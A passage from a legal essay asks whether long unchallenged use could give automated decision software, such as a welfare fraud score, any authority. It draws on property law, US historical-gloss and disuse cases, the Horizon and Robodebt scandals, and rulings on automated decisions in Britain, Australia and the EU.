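Permission is the largest obstacle to any such right against the department. The department chose the program and can switch it off, so the program runs only with the department's permission, and neither the program nor its vendor gains any right against the department, even after thirty years. (The software license is a different permission, from the vendor to the department, to run the code.) Roman jurists added that a possessor cannot change the basis of his possession simply by changing his mind, so a tenant who begins to think of himself as the owner is still a tenant.

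However, the department gave the program permission only to recommend, and the officers have let it decide. That goes beyond the permission, much as the Grahams went beyond theirs by staying after the agreement ended. The manager could write to the staff, "You may follow the score until June, when we will review it." The use would then be by permission again, which in property law is safer for the owner than saying nothing.

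The claimants never gave permission, so the department might try to rely on long practice against them. But the practice was not open, because the program, like the rods under the wharf, works out of sight. Telling claimants about the score would make its use open but would not reveal its errors. They could then object to being scored, but they could not know that the program misread the files of people just out of hospital. Their silence might be evidence that they accepted the score's role, but hardly that they accepted mistakes they could not see.

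The department is in a worse position to complain about hidden errors. It commissioned the program, as Siam asked for the maps, and used the results without checking them. By the 1962 majority's reasoning, it took the risk that they were wrong. Spender would reply that a small department with no data scientists, dependent on a vendor that keeps its methods secret, never had a real chance to check.

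Continuity is harder to assess because the vendor may replace the model every few months. Land law often lets successive occupiers add their years together if each takes over from the last. By analogy, the periods in which successive models score claims can be added together, but only if the role stays roughly the same. In 1875 an English court decided that a right of way acquired by taking farm carts across a common did not extend to carting materials for building new houses. Similarly, if the department replaced its score with an AI agent that investigated claims and suspended payments itself, the earlier years would be poor evidence that anyone had accepted the new arrangement.

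The required period of unchallenged use should not be shorter for automated systems, even though a program can process more claims in a month than an officer does in her career. The period gives people time to notice what is happening and decide whether to object, and faster software does not help them do that.

It is also unclear what would count as contesting the score. A claimant who appeals usually argues that her own payment should continue, not that the department should stop using the program. A hundred appeals could therefore leave the practice unchallenged, though they would give the manager good reason to investigate it.

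The Commission wrote its test for states, but its questions are useful for anyone who stays silent.

| Who is silent | Did they know? | Could they react? | Did the situation call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | No, the letter does not mention the score | They can appeal the decision, but not a score they have never heard of | Yes, they lose money |
| The officer | Yes | Barely, with forty claims each morning | Yes, the decision is legally hers |
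| The manager | Yes | Yes | Yes, the manager supervises her work |
| The legislature | Only if someone reports it | Yes, but slowly | Yes, if it gave the decision to an officer |

Only the manager's silence clearly meets the test, and the officer's is ambiguous. An officer who disagreed with the practice could borrow from the persistent objector rule by objecting in writing to the people who run the program and repeating the objection when the contract came up for renewal. But she could probably exempt only her own decisions. A claimant could not exempt herself unless the department offered a review without the score.

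Customary international law gives software even less basis for authority. Under the Commission's conclusions, custom forms mainly through the practice of states, and sometimes of international organizations. If many governments used algorithms to screen foreign travelers, and the travelers' own governments knew and did not object, a rule allowing such screening might eventually form. But the right to screen would belong to the governments, which could use different software or no software at all.

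### Where the analogy fails

The most basic difference is that a landowner may give his land away, so the law can reasonably let him lose it through neglect. English courts used to explain rights of way by presuming that an earlier owner had granted them in a document since lost, but they would not presume a grant that the owner had no power to make. The officer holds her power under a statute, for the benefit of the public, and cannot give it to a colleague, let alone a vendor, so she should not be able to lose it to them through neglect. Some lawyers speak of "constitutional adverse possession" when one branch of government takes over another's powers, but the phrase is a metaphor.

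The concern for people who relied on the practice survives best. Suppose the program has cleared a claimant every month for three years, and she has signed a lease because the payments kept coming. The department then announces that no officer ever looked at her file, so the payments were invalid and she must return them. Spender's strict test would arguably help her. The department's letters told her she was entitled to the money, she reasonably believed them, and she would be worse off if the department could now deny it. Her claim could still fail, because British and American courts are reluctant to hold an agency to a promise it had no legal power to make.

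Even if she won, her protection would come from the department's conduct, and neither the program nor its vendor would gain any authority over the next claim. The argument for finality is also much weaker here than at Preah Vihear, because a frontier has to stay in place to be useful. A department can honor three years of past payments and still change how it decides new claims tomorrow, though that change will affect more people as more landlords, banks and other agencies rely on the score.

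## Government powers gained by use and lost by disuse

The welfare officer cannot give away a power that a statute entrusts to her, but American courts have let long practice help decide which branch of government holds a power. Using long government practice to interpret the powers a constitution grants is called historical gloss. It matters most in disputes between Congress and the President, because the US Constitution describes the President's powers in a few general phrases and courts seldom rule on them.

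### Oil lands and steel mills

In 1897 Congress opened public land containing oil to any citizen who wanted to explore and buy it. By 1909 companies were claiming it so quickly that officials feared the government would soon have to buy back oil for its navy. President Taft withdrew about three million acres from sale, although no statute gave him that power. A company that had drilled on some of this land argued that a President cannot suspend an act of Congress.

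In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), the Supreme Court held that the President could reserve public land without a statute, because Congress had long known of the practice and had not objected. The Court counted 252 earlier orders of this kind, which had reserved land for Indian reservations, military posts and bird refuges. It reasoned that officials, lawmakers and citizens adjust to a long-standing executive practice because they presume that Congress would have stopped it if it were unauthorized. It compared Congress to any other landowner, who can choose not to insist on his rights, and treated congressional silence as consent that lasted until Congress withdrew it. In 1976, Congress passed a statute expressly repealing the authority Presidents had gained from its acquiescence.

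President Truman had a much shorter history to rely on when he seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In a concurring opinion, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that practice could be a "gloss" on the President's executive power if it was systematic and unbroken, and if Congress had long known of it and never questioned it. He counted twelve seizures by President Roosevelt before Congress passed a seizure law in 1943. Three had statutory authority, and six came after Congress had declared war. Frankfurter thought the three remaining cases, all between June and December 1941, were comparable to Truman's but too few and isolated to establish such a practice.

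Later Presidents have done better under the same approach. *Historical Gloss, Madisonian Liquidation, and the Originalism Debate* notes that the Court invoked Frankfurter's discussion in a 1981 case about the President's settlement of claims. The case arose from the agreement that freed American hostages in Iran, and the President won.

### Recess appointments and "adverse possession"

The President normally needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officials, but can fill vacancies alone during "the Recess of the Senate". In January 2012 the Senate was meeting briefly every Tuesday and Friday, with no business planned. Between two of these meetings, President Obama appointed three members of the National Labor Relations Board. A Pepsi-Cola distributor that had lost a case before the board argued that the appointments were invalid and that the board's order was therefore invalid too.

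*NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) was partly about whether "the Recess" means only the gap between the Senate's formal sessions or also covers breaks within a session. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, found the text ambiguous and looked to past practice. Before the Second World War, Congress rarely took long breaks within a session, but Presidents made appointments when it did. Such breaks later became common, and Presidents made thousands of appointments during them, counting military ones. The Senate as a body had not challenged the practice for at least three-quarters of a century, which Breyer considered long enough to give the practice great weight.

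The Senate once objected to a related practice, in which Presidents used a recess to fill posts that were already vacant when the recess began. In 1863 a Senate committee called this improper, and Congress refused to pay the appointees. But in 1940 Congress agreed to pay many of them, and Breyer concluded that the Senate had dropped its objection. A persistent objector in international law can similarly lose its exemption if it stops objecting.

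Breyer also used practice to limit the President. Nobody could find an appointment made during a mid-session break of less than ten days, so he held that such breaks are normally too short for appointments. He counted the Senate's brief meetings as sessions because the Senate could have done business at them, which meant the break in question had lasted only three days. All nine justices agreed that the appointments were invalid.

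Scalia (2014), in *National Labor Relations Board v. Noel Canning*, accepted this result but accused the majority of adopting an "adverse-possession theory of executive authority". Turley (2013), in *Constitutional Adverse Possession*, had already applied the phrase to recess appointments. Scalia mainly objected that the division of powers protects individuals, so a branch cannot waive it by staying silent. For example, the Court in 1983 struck down a device that let Congress, or a single chamber of it, cancel executive decisions, even though Congress and various Presidents had enacted nearly 300 such provisions over fifty years. The justices examined the device more closely because it was so popular.

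Scalia also thought the contest between the President and the Senate was unfair, because a President can far more easily take a position and defend it for years. He would still let practice guide the reading of an ambiguous clause if the practice had been open, widespread and unchallenged since the country's early days. In his view, mid-session appointments began too late and met too many challenges to qualify.

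Bradley and Siegel (2014), in *After Recess*, replied that historical gloss does not let Presidents gain power by adverse possession if courts apply it cautiously and take concerns like Scalia's seriously. They also argued that judges cannot first decide whether a text is clear and only then look at practice, because practice affects how clear the text seems to them.

The outcome of the case partly supports them. The Senate can still block recess appointments by meeting briefly every three days, so it has not lost much power. But their defense depends on how careful judges are, and Scalia's complaint was that the five justices in the majority had been careless.

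### What silence has to prove

Courts often say that a branch's practice counts only if the other branch acquiesced in it, yet they accept quite weak evidence that it did. Curtis Bradley has explained this by distinguishing four reasons for relying on practice, which require different kinds of proof.

| Reason for relying on practice | Best evidence | Need for acquiescence |
|---|---|---|
| Elected branches have their own duty to interpret the Constitution, and judges should respect their view | What officials have said about the law, even if they never acted on it | Strong: usually both branches must agree about the law |
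| Judges have little else to go on | A stable pattern that does not depend on the judges' own preferences | Weak |
| Practices that last probably work, and ending them may have unforeseen effects | What officials have done over a long period | Weak: the pattern matters more than anyone's opinion of it |
| People have made plans that depend on the practice | Decisions and bargains that rest on it | Uncertain: a court may protect only reasonable reliance |

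The third reason is a modern form of Burke's presumption, and it gives an automated system the easiest route to recognition. A department could show that it had consistently followed a score without showing that anyone with the power to object had agreed to this. The first reason is much harder to satisfy because it would require the legislature and the department to share the view that the law allows a score to determine the decision.

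Even when Congress knows about a practice, its silence may not mean agreement. James Madison expected each branch of government to defend its own powers against the others. Bradley and Morrison (2012), in *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers*, drew on political science to argue that Congress does not do this consistently. Members gain little personally from protecting the powers of Congress. The President can veto a bill that reclaims a power, and many members feel more loyal to their party than to Congress.

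Bradley and Morrison would still let courts consider practice, but they recommend more caution about legislative silence. They would look for objections that fell short of a new law and give more weight to practices that both parties have followed. By their reasoning, a state legislature's failure to ban the welfare department's score would be poor evidence of approval, even if every member had read about the score in the newspaper.

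### How old a practice has to be

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court applied Scalia's phrase to Congress. A 1914 statute let the President remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court had upheld this protection in 1935. In 2025 President Trump fired two commissioners without alleging any of these faults. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, argued that Congress had relied on the 1935 decision to create other independent agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts, who had joined Scalia's opinion in 2014, answered that no branch may "rely on adverse possession" to claim a power that belongs to another. The Court voted six to three to strike down the protection and overrule the 1935 decision.

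Roberts himself relied on practice, though. In 1789 the First Congress debated who could remove the heads of the new departments, and he read its decision as settling that the President could. He also cited a 1926 ruling which stressed that the whole government had acquiesced in that view for three-quarters of a century. The length of a practice did not decide the case, since the commission's protection fell after more than a century. The majority treated early practice as evidence of what the Constitution meant, which Congress could not change through later practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the dissenters' view that early opinion was far more divided and that the ruling upset a practice dating from 1887.

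On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, about a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Court upheld the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Others read the decision more narrowly. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the decision as a ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. According to The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026), the majority only implied that the protection was valid, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh openly endorsed it because of longstanding practice. In *Slaughter*, Roberts had suggested that the Federal Reserve might be a special case if it follows the tradition of the country's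 first two national banks. A fairly modern institution may therefore be safer if judges can link it to much older ones, which would be difficult for a fraud score.

Historical gloss concerns the Constitution, but practice can also affect how courts read ordinary statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. It added that an agency's reading can be especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since. The welfare department would fare poorly under this standard because it bought its program long after the legislature gave the decision to an officer, and it never announced that the law allowed the score to determine the outcome.

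### When disuse counts against a power

Courts also draw conclusions from what officials have not done. In *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), the Supreme Court reasoned that if the officials most likely to use a power have never claimed it, Congress may never have granted it.

For decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that it had no power over tobacco products unless the seller made health claims for them. It changed its position in 1996, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965 while the FDA was denying that it had authority, and the Court concluded that Congress had built its own regulatory scheme on that denial. The Court did not hold that the agency had lost a power by neglecting it, and it accepted that agencies may change their interpretations. In 2009 Congress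 gave the FDA authority to regulate tobacco products.

The Supreme Court relied more directly on disuse in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency base limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency's earlier rules under this provision had made individual plants run more cleanly, but its 2015 plan based limits on power companies shifting from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court called this a newly discovered power in a rarely used part of an old statute. It applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress had chosen broad words so that the agency could deal with new problems.

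The Court returned to disuse in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which held that a 1977 emergency powers act does not let the President impose tariffs. Roberts found it "telling" that no President had used the act for tariffs in half a century. That disuse was better evidence than silence alone, because Presidents had regularly used the act for other purposes and had imposed tariffs under other statutes. But only two justices joined that part of his opinion. Three others reached the same result by reading the text in the ordinary way, so the ruling did not depend on disuse.

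None of these decisions means that a power expires if nobody uses it. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that long disuse is a good reason to check whether a power exists, but that a power Congress did grant survives disuse. He also wrote that unchallenged use does not create a power that never existed. In 1953 the Court let prosecutors use laws from the 1870s, which officials had ignored for decades, to charge a Washington restaurant that had refused to serve Black customers. It held that failing to enforce a law does not repeal it.

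In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), a gun rights case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett criticized a related argument, made by some lawyers, that early legislatures lacked the power to pass any gun law they did not pass. She called this a "use it or lose it" view and objected that it assumes those legislatures used their powers to the full. *The Two Edges of Tradition*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, pairs her objection with Scalia's. If the arguments they criticized were both sound, a government could gain a power it never had by using it, and lose a power it had by not using it.

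Barrett nevertheless joined Roberts's remarks on tariffs. The two positions are compatible, because a legislature's power comes from a constitution, while a President acting under a statute has only the power Congress delegated. How earlier Presidents understood the statute is some evidence of what Congress meant. Still, those Presidents may have thought they had the power but seen no need to use it.

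### The FDA and laboratory tests

For decades the FDA generally chose not to regulate laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs itself, such as a hospital's own genetic test for cancer. A 1976 law gave the FDA authority over medical devices, including the test kits that companies sell to laboratories. By the 1990s the agency was saying publicly that laboratory-developed tests were devices too, but that it would generally not enforce the device requirements against them. In 1988 Congress had strengthened a separate system, run by another agency, for checking the quality of laboratories' work.

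In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out its forbearance toward laboratory-developed tests over four years. It explained that the tests had once been mostly simple and local, but many were now complex, came from large companies and guided serious treatment decisions nationwide. It estimated that about 1,200 laboratories offered some 80,000 of them. A bill to create a new system for regulating the tests had already stalled in Congress.

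Trade groups representing laboratories and molecular pathologists sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Sean Jordan, struck down the whole rule. He relied mainly on the meaning of "device", holding that the word covers physical articles and that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service that uses them. He also thought the separate system for regulating laboratories showed that Congress had not left them to the FDA. The agency did not appeal, and it removed the new wording from its regulations that September.

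The FDA's past non-enforcement was only a secondary reason for the ruling. Jordan wrote that the FDA's position conflicted with "longstanding industry practice", but if a test is not a device, the FDA would have lacked the power even if it had enforced the requirements since 1976. The case is therefore weak evidence that a regulator can lose a power it really has by not using it.

A regulator's statements while it waits to act may matter more than how long it waits. The FDA denied that it had the power to regulate tobacco, and Congress legislated on that basis. With laboratory tests, the agency claimed the power and announced that it was choosing not to use it, much as a landowner gives walkers permission to cross his field. The second approach was better for preserving a power, but it could not give the FDA one that it lacked.

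Years of non-enforcement had a clearer effect on the rule itself. The FDA planned not to require premarket review for most tests already on the market, partly because patients and doctors depended on them. Non-enforcement had therefore reduced what the agency was willing to do before any judge ruled.

### Firms that grow before regulators act

The laboratories expanded while the FDA openly held back. Other firms start in a legal gray area, or break the rules, and try to change the law once they are large. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), by the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, describes this strategy and argues that changing the law is a significant part of the business plan for companies such as Uber and Airbnb. Such a firm tries to grow "too big to ban" before officials respond, and then asks its customers to pressure politicians.

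In 2015, New York's mayor proposed to limit the number of Uber cars. The company added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits they could expect under the limit, and the city dropped the plan. But the city adopted a limit on new cars in 2018, when Uber was much larger, so the company's size had not given it a right to keep growing.

The maker of a popular chatbot could follow this strategy, since users would notice if a city or country blocked the chatbot. A vendor of fraud scores would find it harder, because few claimants would campaign to keep a program that flags them. The vendor's support would have to come from the welfare departments that depend on the program.

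In the United States, growth can also strengthen a firm's legal position. Under the major questions doctrine, judges become more skeptical of a regulator's claim to power as the economic stakes rise. In the tobacco case, the Court pointed to the industry's importance to the economy. Suppose a consumer agency has an old, vaguely worded power over unfair lending and leaves AI loan scoring alone for fifteen years. If most banks use AI scoring by then, a court may treat the agency's long inaction and the size of the market as reasons to doubt that Congress authorized the agency to regulate such scoring. A clear statute would remove most of that doubt, however large the market.

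### Homeland Security's surveillance towers

Federal agencies can also leave safeguards unused through how they classify their own AI systems. Under a policy memo that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 (M-25-21), a system is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This can be true even if a person oversees the decision. For high-impact systems, the agency must assess the system's effects, train its staff and let affected people appeal, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement.

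Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticizes the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for avoiding the "high-impact" label. DHS concluded that several tools the memo presumes to be high-impact were not, because it does not fully rely on their output. One is a system of border surveillance towers with software that scans camera images, assesses whether an object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS says the software "merely alerts" agents when it detects the kind of object it was trained to recognize.

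Froude, an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal group that has repeatedly sued the Trump administration, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves. The alerts therefore determine where armed officers go, and even an encounter without an arrest can seriously affect a migrant.

The department has a reasonable point about the towers. An agent can look at the image and see whether it shows a person, which is much easier than checking a fraud score, and the alert does not determine what happens when officers arrive. Froude also argues that nobody can review an output without being influenced by it. That argument is too broad, since it would make almost any AI output a principal basis for what follows.

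But her argument about where officers go is stronger, because the memo covers actions as well as final decisions, and sending officers is an action. The department's general reason also does not meet the memo's test. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so an agency may rely heavily on a system without relying on it fully. How much the agents' review adds depends on how carefully they look, which a one-line explanation cannot show.

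If the budget office accepts such explanations every year, it is practicing forbearance toward another part of the government, and other agencies may start to copy the wording. The office would keep its power, because it wrote the memo and can rewrite it. It would more likely run into the problem the FDA faced with laboratory tests. By the time officials decided that the towers needed stricter safeguards, agents might depend on them so heavily that the new requirements would exempt every tower already in use.

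## How courts and statutes treat machine outputs

Homeland Security decided for itself how to classify its surveillance towers, but when a dispute over an automated system reaches a court or legislature, that body must decide the legal status of the system's output. English courts presume that computers work properly. Australian social security law treats decisions made by a computer program as decisions made by a senior official. An Australian court refused to treat a computer-generated letter as a decision, and the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as a decision even when a bank formally makes the decision.

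### Presumed correct: computers in English trials

English judges presume that a mechanical instrument was working unless someone produces evidence that it was not. They developed this presumption for devices such as traffic lights, whose faults soon become obvious because thousands of people watch them every day. *Computer evidence*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), bases the presumption for computers on a Latin maxim meaning "all things are presumed to have been done correctly". Judges have used the same maxim to presume that someone who acts as a public official holds a valid appointment.

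For a time Parliament was stricter about computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that misuse of the computer had not made the record inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal because it thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by incorrect data entry, which section 69 did nothing to prevent. The repeal took effect in 2000, and the old presumption that machines work properly applied again.

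The Post Office had just introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes reported cash shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. The Post Office demanded that the subpostmasters who ran the branches make up the shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of convictions at more than 900. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for the repeal of section 69 and then prosecuted without having to prove that Horizon worked.

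A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was working properly by producing some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults, while a subpostmaster saw only a shortfall on a screen. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that a court could accept the figure on the screen as evidence of a real shortfall unless the defendant showed that the computer was faulty.

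It is unclear how many convictions the presumption caused. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the news site Post Office Scandal, says that to its author's knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's problems and disclose them to defendants.

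Section 69 might not have helped much, because prosecutors could satisfy it easily. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. In the 1990s, while section 69 was still law, the Post Office also prosecuted subpostmasters who used Capture, a faulty program that preceded Horizon. But the presumption meant that the Post Office usually didn't need a witness to vouch for Horizon, so it had less reason to find out whether anyone could honestly do so.

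Reform has been slow. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption and warned that requiring proof for every device could delay trials, noting that rape cases often rely on digital evidence. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69 (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she offered a milder version, which would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. She withdrew both proposals. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He told the House that France, Germany and India demand more proof of reliability and that their criminal processes "have not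 ground to a halt" (Hansard).

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rule changes in May 2026 for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) describe the changes as a way to promote compliance with existing conditions for hearsay, which matter when a computer record depends on what a person typed in. They also mention "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to establish in every case that a computer was working. The changes would leave the presumption in place. The committee probably could not abolish it, since its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) state that procedure rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, a matter for the common law. The bill has meanwhile become an act without either of Chakrabarti's amendments.

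American judges have considered a narrower rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed that a machine's output offered without an expert witness must meet the reliability test for experts if the same statement from a person would count as expert evidence. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments, so unlike the English presumption, it distinguishes a thermometer from a program that in effect gives an opinion. The committee took up the proposal again in May 2026, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

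A legislature can also create a presumption against the machine. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes an EU directive on defective products that lets courts presume an AI system caused a victim's harm if the system's complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove. The developer, which has the logs, must then produce evidence that the system did not cause the harm.

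### Treated as an official's decision

Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions. A program's decision counts as the Secretary's own, even if no officer has read the file. Lawyers call this a deeming provision, a rule under which people must treat something as true whether or not it is.

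If the welfare department had such a statute, the officer could stop signing letters. The program would suspend payments in the Secretary's name, and a claimant would appeal against the Secretary as before. Parliament can thus give the program's decisions legal force with one clause, which thirty years of unchallenged use could not do, but the authority goes to the Secretary, not to the program or its vendor.

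Deeming determines whose decision it is, but does not make it correct or lawful. In 2022 Australia's Parliament changed the rules so that officials could choose whether to cancel the payments of job seekers who missed certain requirements, but the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically. Nobody had designed it to consider a person's circumstances, so it could not make the choice the law gave the Secretary. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported in 2025 that the system had unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments over about two years.

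Australian migration law has a similar deeming provision with an extra safeguard. If the program was not working correctly, the minister may replace its decision with one more favorable to the applicant. This is nearly the reverse of the English presumption, because the statute provides a remedy for malfunctions, although someone still has to notice them.

### Refused: the letter that nobody decided to send

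In 2014 an official at the Australian Taxation Office typed details of a taxpayer's debt into a program that produced standard letters. The official did not see the resulting letter before it went out. The letter told the taxpayer, Pintarich, that he could pay a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest, by the end of January. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest and said that nobody had agreed to waive it.

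In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter could have been the outward act, but no official had concluded that Pintarich should be excused from paying the interest.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented because he thought the legal meaning of "decision" could not stay fixed while automated systems increasingly produced results without anyone thinking about them first. The tax office had sent a letter in its own name, and a reasonable reader would have taken it as a decision. If an agency could disown such a letter by citing its employee's private intention, people could not safely rely on what the government wrote to them.

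The majority's approach is understandable for what was essentially a clerical error, but it works badly when a system runs without people. If no official ever thinks about a case, then on a strict reading there is no decision. An agency could go back on a promise in a computer-generated letter, and a claimant who received a harmful letter might have nothing to challenge under a statute that allows review only of decisions. The claimant might still have a remedy, because Australian courts have other ways to review what officials do. Kerr's approach avoids the problem by focusing on what the agency did, which a court can establish from the letter itself.

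The welfare officer's case is harder than any that either opinion had to address. She knows that each letter suspends a payment, and she intends to send it, so there is at least a minimal mental process. But she concludes that she should follow the score, not that the claimant probably committed fraud.

### Looking behind the signature

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organization could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Under similar British rules that applied before 2026, many AI systems produced recommendations rather than decisions for this reason, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

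In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for companies that sell automated scores to argue that only their customers make decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

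The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise neither the bank nor SCHUFA would have to explain the refusal, because the bank had never seen the calculation and SCHUFA could say that it had not made the lending decision. The German court that referred the case reported that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case.

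Of these rulings, this one comes closest to recognizing de facto control, because the result depends on how lenders behave and not on who signs the refusal. But it gave SCHUFA legal duties toward the people it scored, not a right to have banks follow its scores. A court applying the same reasoning to the welfare department would want to know how often officers departed from the score, though a low override rate could also mean that the score was usually right.

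Britain had left the EU by then, so its courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but need not follow it. Since February 2026, four new articles of the UK GDPR have replaced the old restriction:

- Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it.
- Article 22B limits such decisions when they use especially sensitive information, such as health records.
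- Article 22C requires organizations to tell people about significant automated decisions, and to let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful human involvement.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, which helps London councils use technology, notes that British data protection law has no concept of artificial intelligence as such. A simple spreadsheet formula could therefore fall under its articles on automated decisions if it decided someone's claim.

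The new law is more permissive than the old one because organizations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide the safeguards. It is also harder to satisfy with a signature alone. An officer who approves forty recommendations each morning without opening a file would have trouble showing that her involvement was meaningful. Article 22D is the weak point because ministers could use it to write regulations that treat a quick glance as meaningful involvement, which would be another form of deeming.

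### The duty to inquire

Under British administrative law, courts can also examine how an official reached a decision they signed, without first classifying it as automated. In a 1976 dispute between the education minister and the council in Tameside, near Manchester, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. Courts have since applied this test to public bodies generally, and Samiul Huq, among others, has applied it to automated decision-making.

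Under the statute, the welfare officer must decide whether she suspects fraud. If she checks only whether the score is above 80, she has answered a different question. And if the department has never found out what the score measures or how often it is wrong, it has arguably not taken reasonable steps to inform itself. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* makes a similar point about councils that cannot explain where an AI system's key inputs came from or how good they are.

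The duty might extend beyond the individual file. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether people can use this duty, among others, to challenge a public body's failure to collect information about how its policies work. If they can, a department that never traced the people it wrongly flagged could not defend itself by saying it had no evidence of errors.

Courts usually let public bodies decide how much to investigate, and intervene only when the choice was irrational. A department might therefore satisfy them by commissioning one reasonable test of its software. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that administrative law will have to become more nuanced to deal with problems such as opacity and errors that spread across many cases.

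Courts have been more demanding where discrimination is at issue. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition software, even though an officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it. The force had not done what it reasonably could to find out whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer would not disclose its training data. Spender's small, dependent state might have had an excuse for trusting its expert, but the court expected a police force to check the software or not use it.

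Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, whose advice led to the repeal of section 69, has taken on a project about automated decisions in the public sector. The Commission may eventually propose clearer rules.

### How Robodebt avoided a precedent

All these doctrines depend on someone bringing a case that ends in a ruling. Although many people objected to Australia's Robodebt scheme, it ran for about four years without a ruling that bound the government.

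From 2015, the government compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with annual figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. Suppose a student earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging assigned her $1,000 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. Her entitlement depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight, which the average could not show.

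Some people appealed to a tribunal and won on this ground. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, set aside several such debts in 2017. But first-level decisions were private and did not bind the government in other cases. If the government had appealed, a higher level of the tribunal would normally have published its reasons, and the dispute could have gone on to the Federal Court. The government did not appeal these losses and continued to average other people's incomes.

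An agency may have innocent reasons not to appeal, since an appeal can cost more than a small debt is worth. That explanation is weaker when the agency keeps losing on the same point of law and the same method produces hundreds of thousands of debts. In 2018 the government also had a law firm's draft advice that cast doubt on the scheme, but it never asked the firm to finalize the advice.

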